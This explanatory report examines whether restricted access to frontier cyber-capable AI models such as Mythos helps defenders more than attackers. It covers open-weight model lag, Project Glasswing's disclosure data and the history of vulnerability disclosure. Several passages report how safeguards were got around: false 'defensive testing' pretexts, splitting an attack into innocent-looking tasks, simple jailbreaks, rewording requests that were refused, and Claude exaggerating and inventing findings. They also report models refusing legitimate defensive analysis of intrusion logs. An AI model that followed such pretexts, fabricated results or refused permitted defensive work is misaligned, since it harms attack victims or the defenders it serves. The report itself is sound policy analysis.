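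Having the source code is normally another advantage, because the owner can find and fix flaws before release. The volunteer has less of this advantage than a company with private code, because attackers can read the volunteer's code as soon as it is public and search it for flaws without accessing a victim's network.

Attackers can choose their target and their moment, and they may need only one opening. Whether a stronger defender can stop a weaker attacker depends heavily on how much their searches overlap. Lohn imagines a defending agent that finds and closes a million possible openings, and a weaker attacking agent that finds a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker succeeds when any of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. For instance, if a defender has closed 99% of the openings and an attacker finds 100 at random, the chance that at least one still works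 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance falls to zero if the defender finds and closes every opening the attacker finds.

But a single flaw is often not enough for an attack. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers often need to take several steps, and that defenders may detect any of them. If an attack has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack goes unnoticed only about a third of the time. This helps organizations only if a person or a reliable program is watching the alerts.

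Mistakes also affect attackers and defenders differently. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again, though repeated failures may expose them. A defender who installs a bad update can shut down their own systems, as happened to airlines after a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024. Some of the delay in patching is therefore sensible caution, and a model that only writes patches faster won't remove that delay.

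### Why the balance differs by task

Tests of AI agents don't consistently favor attack or defense. In *BountyBench*, which used models from 2025, Codex with the model o3 patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. The researchers' own agents were more balanced, patching 35% to 60% and exploiting 37.5% to 67.5%. The software around a model evidently affects whether it appears better at attack or defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents attacked and defended at the same time. When a defense counted only if it kept the service running, the difference between attack and defense was not statistically significant. This is evidence against a large, inevitable advantage for attackers, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

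*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes an analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that additional investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. Better tools could therefore help a browser maker that has already fixed most of its easy flaws, while making things worse for a program that few people have ever checked.

Finding flaws faster also doesn't help much if defenders can't patch them quickly enough, for example because they have too few people to install patches. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which more attackers can gather around a flaw until it is patched. In this model, the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

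*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* predicts that AI will benefit attackers more in the short term, though the balance may later shift toward defenders. Lohn concludes that cybersecurity is too varied for a single answer about which side benefits more. Lohn's view is more useful for deciding what to restrict, because an overall advantage for either side would not justify blocking patching or make it safe to give everyone exploit chains.

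### Which defensive tasks require an attack

A small defender can do a lot without any offensive capability. They can install updates, patch known flaws, write detection rules, investigate suspicious logs and review their own code for flaws that public models can find. They can also compile their programs with standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that Codex had broken into and rebuilt them with these protections, and Codex then succeeded against only two. Chance and technical failures account for some of the drop, but records of individual attempts show that the protections blocked attacks that had worked before.

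Other tasks have no full substitute. Proving a flaw like Lunary's requires carrying out the forbidden action, and learning whether a particular network would stop a break-in requires attempting one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that defenders must exploit their own systems to predict how attackers will act. It proposes confining offensive agents to audited test environments and using the findings to train agents that can only defend. Such agents might recognize many common weaknesses in a small clinic's network, but the test environments behind their training won't contain the clinic's own mistakes.

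Small defenders seldom need exploit chains, because fixing one necessary link breaks the chain. The volunteer can repair the unpacking program with nothing more dangerous than a file that crashes it. But if the clinic wants to know whether an intruder could get from its public website to its patient records, somebody with permission will have to try.

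## Do the restrictions keep these capabilities from attackers?

When an AI company refuses to write an exploit for the volunteer, it withholds something useful from a defender. The refusal is justified only if attackers also go without the exploit, or at least get it later or with more trouble. By late 2026 the simplest way around the restrictions was to download an open-weight model, so how much the restrictions hinder attackers depends largely on how far those models trail the restricted ones.

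### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. The later estimate doesn't necessarily mean the lag grew, because the two groups ran different tests and counted the months differently.

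AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or reverse engineering a program. GLM‑5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models of February. The lag was nearly seven months when models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert some 20 hours. GLM‑5.2 got about as far there as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found GLM‑5.2 similar in cyber skills to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February.

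Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* presents Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on an index that combines results from various cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's newer model, GLM‑5.3, scores 160, between GPT‑5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT‑5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some scores come from only a few tests.

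Epoch AI appears to count back from October, when it published the estimate, rather than from mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM‑5.3. AISI's method, which counts from one release to the other, gives roughly five months. By Epoch AI's method, the lag shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one.

The type of task matters at least as much as the counting. Z.ai reported that GLM‑5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. But GLM‑5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. OpenAI later reported 100% for Astra on the same test. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had an even larger gap in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that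 it produced no complete exploit for any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable models produced 20 on average.

Restriction therefore seems to delay exploit writing more than it delays the search for flaws. That suits defenders fairly well, since they usually need a list of flaws first.

### When a head start helps

Suppose vetted defenders get a new capability today, and attackers get it G months later, when an equally good open-weight model appears. A small defender needs R months to find the flaws in its systems and install the fixes. If it starts today, attackers can use the capability against it for R − G months, or not at all if R is smaller than G. If everyone gets the capability today, the defender is exposed for all R months. The table gives the months of exposure for a few values of R and G.

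| Time the defender needs (R) | No head start | Head start of 4 months | Head start of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 months | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Hospital systems take about fifteen months on average to deploy fixes. A seven-month head start nearly halves the exposure, but the remaining eight months give an intruder plenty of time. Some systems will need much longer. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, from the British research institute BISI, cites Anthropic's view that securing critical infrastructure may take years.

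The table also assumes that the small defender can start today. A defender without access has to wait L months for approval or for someone else's fixes, so its exposure becomes L + R − G. Suppose a clinic needs two months to finish its work and attackers are six months behind. If it gets the fixes at once, it finishes four months before attackers catch up. If it has to wait six months for the open-weight model, it is exposed for two months, the same as without any restriction, only later. But if an attacker steals an approved account after one month, the waiting clinic is exposed for seven months, which is worse than the two months it would have faced under general release.

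Publishing a fix can also shorten the head start. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which GLM‑5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit, described in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, let a website copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Users are exposed to flaws like these once developers publish the fix, even if attackers would have needed many more months to find the flaws themselves, so installing fixes quickly matters more than discovering flaws early.

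### False stories and failed safeguards

Attackers can sometimes get these capabilities without waiting for an open-weight model, by stealing an approved account, applying under a false identity, or writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

The best-documented case involved a group that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, and it split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. The attack took place in 2025, before the company's access programs existed, but a dishonest applicant could tell the same story. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded.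 Anthropic detected the campaign because it could monitor how its model was being used, which nobody can do for a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer.

Safeguards on hosted models have since improved. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can keep trying, but OpenAI also places tighter restrictions on accounts it considers higher-risk. Attackers face much weaker barriers with open-weight models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get around GLM‑5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which simply repeated its request when DeepSeek's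 V4‑Pro refused a task, also reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models.

### Who misuses the models

Until 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the known misuse of language models consisted mostly of better phishing messages, faster malware development, translation and research on targets. The attackers in the 2025 campaign went much further by using Claude to break into other organizations, although their tools were unsophisticated and largely open source. Claude also exaggerated findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work. The campaigns observed so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords.

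Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, adds that attackers use AI to clone websites and carry out parts of attacks, but had seen no increase in zero-days by September. Sanabria attributes this to opportunistic criminals doing well enough with years-old flaws. Their victims would gain more from installing updates than from a model that finds new flaws.

Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM‑5.3's weights. In October, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", and more reports of hacks. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures show that people are finding far more flaws, but they don't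 show that attackers used open-weight models to exploit them.

These cases come from investigators and from companies that monitor their own services. A careful criminal running an open-weight model is much less likely to appear in this evidence, so it probably understates criminal use of those models.

### Whom the restrictions stop

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that tiered access fails to stop attackers while shutting out smaller defenders. It relies partly on tests by the company Aisle, in which eight cheaper models all detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they didn't have to search the rest of the system.

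R Street also argues that if a bank and its attackers had the same model, the bank would be ahead because it could scan its own source code continuously. This is a good argument for giving the model to a bank, but a weaker one for giving it to a clinic that runs other companies' software and has no source code to scan.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security specialist Saxe argues that attackers have never lacked ways to break into systems. Over a long career, Saxe has seen penetration testers reach their goals alarmingly often. If a shortage of new flaws had been holding attackers back, AI should already have caused a surge in breaches, but Saxe saw none. Saxe argues that AI labor could help defenders more than attackers, because defenders lack the time to fix the flaws they already know about.

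Companies were restricting the strongest models at the time, so the missing surge could mean either that restriction was unnecessary or that it was working. Another post by Saxe, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes "serious friction" that had kept attackers from using AI agents in earnest until GLM‑5.2 came out. The two posts are compatible if attackers had enough flaws to exploit but lacked the cheap labor to exploit them. Even so, the second post implies that keeping capable agents away from attackers had been useful for a while.

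If open-weight models are good enough to make the restrictions pointless, as critics of restriction argue, they are also good enough for many of the defenders whom the restrictions exclude. The critics' best answer is that attackers can switch to these models more easily. A criminal doesn't need a manager's approval to run a Chinese model and can tolerate a tool that often fails, while a hospital's staff have to worry about patient data, contracts and keeping the systems running.

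Defenders of restriction reply that delay, cost and monitoring still stop less able attackers. Delay is the best supported of these, particularly for writing exploits. Monitoring works only while attackers use a company's service, though it did expose the 2025 campaign. Cost is a weak barrier. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro.

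Setting up a large model and telling it what to do still takes some skill, which may keep some people out, but that barrier is getting lower. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM‑5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Saxe expects criminals to sell access to such models as a service, much as others have passed around cracked copies of older security tools.

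### What defenders gain and lose by switching

Security companies have also begun to switch to open-weight models, or at least to keep one in reserve. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), Hugging Face's staff had 17,600 intrusion logs to examine, but Claude Opus and Fable largely refused to analyze the attackers' commands and exploits. The staff moved the work to GLM‑5.2, which they ran on their own computers.

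Rewording a request is sometimes enough to avoid a refusal. The security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a Windows flaw, and many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most completed the task once the team described only the suspicious network traffic, though one major model refused every version. Fifteen security vendors have formed an alliance that promotes designs that let customers swap one model for another. Besides helping with refusals, using several models can uncover more vulnerabilities. In tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

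A small defender who switches to one of these models avoids the identity check and the wait for approval. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can keep sensitive data private, and no company or government can withdraw the model overnight, as happened to Fable 5 in June. But the largest of these models are far too big for an ordinary office computer. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Most small defenders would therefore rent a hosted copy and have to trust another company with their data. Z.ai itself offers a service called OpenVuln that scans code with GLM‑5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

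Reliability is a more serious drawback. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM‑5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. An attacker may not care if such an agent damages the wrong machine, but a clinic that lets one test its live network could lose access to its patient records.

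The volunteer is in a better position. An open-weight model would probably try to write the file that crashes the unpacking program, and perhaps the full exploit, without requiring proof of identity. The code is already public, so the volunteer can send it to a hosting company without revealing anything, but the stranger's unpublished report is worth keeping off a server the volunteer has no reason to trust. If the model gets the file wrong, it can only damage a spare laptop.

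## Did selective early access make software safer?

Firms that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 disclosed many more flaws in their products than firms without early access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Anyone who installs their updates benefits, including people Anthropic would never have let into the program. There is much weaker evidence that attackers succeeded less often, and almost none on what a small defender would have done with the same model.

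### Who got Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. They are the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. The partners could use Mythos on open-source software as well as their own. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

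Anthropic chose organizations whose software reaches the most people. A flaw in Windows can expose a clinic, its suppliers and its patients at once, so one repair at Microsoft can protect them all. On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few small defenders have that reach, though a volunteer whose program is built into thousands of others might come close. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, and its current access tiers admit some of them.

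Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent security researchers had no access either. Ee and Kraprayoon were more concerned about what they call trailing-edge organizations, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run important systems but chronically underinvest in security. The scarcity of skilled human attackers has partly protected these organizations, but cheap AI attacks could quickly remove that protection.

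### How large the head start was

Mythos had a clear lead in writing exploits. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73% of expert-level tasks and became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

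Mythos's lead in finding flaws is less certain. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners when Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work may come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That would still save maintainers a lot of time.

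The effect of early access is also hard to separate from the effect of money, since $100 million pays for a great deal of bug-hunting with any good model. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organizations in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of that increase probably came from greater interest in looking for bugs.

### Comparing firms with and without access

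In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared firms that had Mythos with firms that could not get it, to separate the effect of access from everything else that changed in 2026. The group with access was the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms. Mosk counted the publicly recorded vulnerabilities in each firm's products for the six months before the launch and the six months after.

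The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a partner goes from 30 disclosures a month to 75, while a firm without access goes from 10 to 12.5. The partner's disclosures grew by a factor of 2.5 and the other firm's by 1.25, so the method credits access with a doubling. Mosk estimates this for all the firms together with the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

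where N is the number of a firm's vulnerabilities published in a month. The firm effect allows for lasting differences, such as size, and the month effect allows for changes that affect everyone. What remains is β, the estimated effect of access.

Mosk uses Chinese firms as the comparison group because they could never join Glasswing. Almost any other firm might have been among the unnamed organizations Anthropic admitted in June. Chinese firms also make similar products, including phones, routers and operating systems. The comparison requires only that the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing, not that the groups disclose equally often.

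Mosk found no sign that tighter disclosure rules in China had distorted this result. Vendors there must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and nobody may share the details with foreign organizations other than the vendor. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Mythos would have looked better than it was. Instead, disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers received credit for them.

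The Chinese firms had AI, but it was weaker. On one test of exploit writing, Mythos scored 57.2 and GLM‑5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, which the Chinese firms could not use, scored 40.7. An American clinic that can buy GPT‑5.5 therefore has less to gain from Mythos than Huawei does, and Mosk's result probably overstates the clinic's gain.

### More flaws disclosed

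Mosk estimates β at 0.784, so access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. Before the launch, the partners averaged 29 disclosures a month each, so this is about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, which allow the most damage, rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. The increase included memory errors like the one in the volunteer's program, as well as flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

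The increase was very uneven. Google went from 70 disclosures a month before the launch to 671 over the summer, while the Linux Foundation went from 8.9 to 9.5. But the effect is still large when any one of the thirteen firms is left out. Mosk also tried other comparisons, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
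| The same firms, allowing the partners their own growth trend | 99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February, when Opus 4.6 came out | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |
| All Chinese firms, pretending the launch came a year earlier | None |

The 40% estimate covers only the first two months, because Mosk had to stop before the June expansion. The gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second. Some of the 26 firms may have had Mythos. Anthropic was already describing one of them, the web security and performance company Cloudflare, as a partner in May.

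The February result matters more for people without special access. Opus 4.6 was on general sale outside the countries Anthropic excludes. Mosk attributes a rise of about 57% to the period since its release, on top of the 63% for Mythos. Some of the 57% may be due to Mythos, since partners were using it in March, before the announcement, but some probably came from Opus 4.6, which the volunteer could have bought.

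People without Mythos evidently also added a lot to the surge. The partners' own security teams went from about 4 published finds a month per firm to 32, which is the clearest sign that access helped, but reports from individuals with no stated employer also rose, from 11 to 33. These people generally had only weaker, public models, and for much of the period Anthropic's strict filters on Fable 5, the strongest public model, blocked many searches for vulnerabilities.

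### Fixes kept pace, at least for disclosed flaws

Mosk checked whether repairs slowed down by looking at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes on outside researchers' findings, had reported to vendors. The partners did not take longer to fix these flaws, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Before they got access, the partners had fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days. The organizations that package Linux for users also kept up, shipping fixes in a median of one day, although their security teams did not have Mythos.

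These figures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the thirteen firms. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Many of these may be in companies' internal systems and will never appear in a public record. Others may still be unfixed.

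Patches written quickly may also be flawed. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) evaluated patches that GPT‑5.5 and Opus 4.8 wrote for six complex, high-impact flaws. The patches seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. The study did not test Mythos, and the Glasswing partners have engineers who can check patches, but a maintainer working alone is more likely to miss such a mistake.

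### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The drop mostly reflects the larger number of disclosures, so it does not show a large gain in safety.

If attackers exploit five of 350 flaws in one month and five of 1,000 in another, the share exploited falls from 1.4% to 0.5% even though the number stays the same. Mosk found much the same pattern, with no significant change in the number of exploited vulnerabilities at the partners compared with the large non-Chinese firms. The partners still had about four zero-days a month, too few for Mosk to detect even a fairly large drop within half a year.

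The fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk calls it "suggestive rather than established". It was statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the large non-Chinese firms. Investigators also tend to notice attacks on Chinese products much later, a median of 175 days after publication, so an early comparison includes few Chinese cases.

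Thousands of extra disclosures did not set off a wave of attacks on the partners' products, which is still useful to know. Mosk can rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. A benefit may also take longer to appear, because many of the exploits attackers used in the summer probably date from before April, and the hidden flaws that partners remove leave fewer for attackers to find later.

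### What happened to researchers without access

Independent researchers often earn money from bug bounties, so partners with Mythos began competing with them to find the same flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. The first group reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and its members were as likely as before to report something in a given month.

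These changes are small in absolute terms. Most researchers report a flaw only occasionally, so the 57% drop amounts to about one fewer finding every two years for a researcher who had focused on the partners. The increase elsewhere is about one more every three years. Part of the drop may be a continuation of a decline that began in 2025. But total outside reports to the partners tripled, mainly because of people who had no credits in 2024.

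Exclusion therefore did not drive established researchers out of the field, but it may have cost them income. Large vendors run well-funded bounty programs, and Mosk did not measure whether the researchers earned as much elsewhere. Newcomers with public AI tools may also have found some of the bugs these researchers would have reported, which would have happened even without Glasswing.

The change is mostly good for the vendors whose code they moved to, who received more scrutiny from experienced people without needing access to Mythos. But these vendors range from large companies such as Samsung to people who write website plugins, and Mosk's figures don't show how much of the extra work reached small projects. A volunteer who receives a good report still has to write the fix, perhaps without the model that helped find similar flaws at Google.

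### The dispute over open-source fixes

Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself, which has drawn the sharpest criticism of any part of Glasswing. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source software. VulnCheck argues that Anthropic is leaving the work of checking findings to maintainers.

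The public count of 217 fixes covers only flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. It leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, misleadingly presented the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of Firefox, 180 of them rated high-severity, as Pesoli and colleagues note. Even for open-source projects, 217 may be too low. Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

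VulnCheck is right that maintainers are struggling to keep up. By May, some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A company like Google can assign more engineers when Mythos finds more flaws, but a volunteer maintainer usually can't.

### What reached small defenders

A clinic could benefit from Glasswing without joining it. The clinic probably uses Windows, a major browser and some of the partners' network equipment, and it gets the repairs when it installs the partners' updates. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw, which protects everyone whose devices receive the fix, including people who have never heard of wolfSSL.

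Mosk did not observe whether users installed the updates. The surge may even harm those who install them late. The number of partner vulnerabilities with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers have not yet used noticeably more of these flaws, but anyone who has fallen behind on updates now faces more published exploits.

Better shared software also does little about weaknesses that exist only in one organization's systems. If the clinic has left an old account active or written its own faulty booking page, a Microsoft update won't fix it. Glasswing partners could use Mythos on such problems. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, yet it had no new entries in the public vulnerability records for April and May. At a partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Neither benefit would show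 up in Mosk's data, and the clinic had no comparable help.

The results for the thirteen firms are also weak evidence of what the clinic could have done with Mythos. Most of the firms are large software makers with security teams and established ways to ship fixes. A small software company is more like the clinic, and it may not need a restricted model to make progress. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security scanner to Enterprise customers, those customers used it with the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers.

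Mosk compares firms with and without Mythos at a time when attackers didn't have it, so the study can't show whether general release would have been better or worse for small defenders. If Mythos had been generally available in April, the clinic could have used it to test its booking page, but attackers could also have used it to find flaws in that page.

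## What happened when earlier security tools were open to anyone?

Security researchers argued for decades before Mythos about whether to publish things that help both attackers and defenders, and neither side was entirely right. Publishing the details of a flaw seems to have sped up both attacks and repairs, but publishing a finished exploit before a patch existed mostly helped attackers. Screening customers slowed criminals but didn't stop them, and export controls hindered researchers until governments narrowed the rules.

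### Publishing the details of flaws

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people who found a vulnerability often posted it on a public mailing list, sometimes with exploit code and before any patch existed. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, said it forced software makers to act, while critics said it left users defenseless.

Supporters of public disclosure were probably right that it pressured vendors to release patches. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The estimate depends on how the study adjusts for differences between flaws and vendors. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the same data went without a patch, without those adjustments, and the curve did not fit the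 popular belief that disclosure makes vendors patch faster.

It is harder to find out whether publication also brings more attacks, because victims often miss attacks or don't report them. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities on 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet only to attract attackers. A honeypot has no ordinary users, so attacks on it are easy to recognize. The counts covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003.

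Publishing flaws increased attacks in both of the study's basic comparisons. In the simpler one, flaws that became public drew 0.74 more attacks per machine per day than flaws that stayed secret. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, the increase was about 0.11. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day in the simple comparison but increased them by 0.17 in the regression.

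A patch protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers what was wrong. Attackers took an average of 16 days to start on a flaw published with a patch, compared with 40 days for one published without. When Arora and colleagues also accounted for the time that had passed, they concluded that patching a known flaw reduces attacks overall. But attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws, which leaves little data for such fine distinctions. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organization, and they can't show how many real systems an attack would have damaged.

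*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws published immediately with flaws first reported privately. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner, reach more firms, and end sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for the LSE's business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham take the earlier end as a sign that defenders also protected themselves earlier, since attackers abandon a flaw once it stops working.

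That result is weak evidence about a clinic without security staff, because all 960 firms had intrusion detection. The researchers warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm. They also found a larger effect when many flaws came out at once, possibly because attackers choose moments when defenders are busy, as defenders have been for months in 2026.

Some companies tried a middle course, similar to today's access programs, in which they paid researchers for flaws and told their own clients how to protect themselves before the public knew. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey) examined two years of security alerts and found that flaws handled this way had a lower risk of exploitation and drew fewer attacks, which also spread less. An earlier version by Ransbotham and colleagues (2008) had found later and fewer attacks but no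 lower chance that a flaw would be exploited at all, so the lower risk of exploitation is less certain.

People who could not pay had to wait for the public announcement. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models such a broker and concludes that, if unregulated, it almost always leaves society worse off than a public body that informs everyone. Subscriptions are worth more when going without one is dangerous, so the broker has a reason to let information leak. The lower number of attacks in the alert data suggests that leaks were not a large problem in practice, but brokers in those years also had a reputation to build.

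### SATAN, the free scanner

In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that examined the computers on a network, listed their weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that an industry newspaper had compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". The weaknesses SATAN looked for were all public already, but in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to read about them.

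In Farrow (2014), *Interview with Dan Farmer*, Farmer recalls that his employer, Silicon Graphics, told him he could release SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a company product, not release it, or leave. He left. A customers-only release would have been an early form of differential access, open to anyone who could afford a Silicon Graphics workstation.

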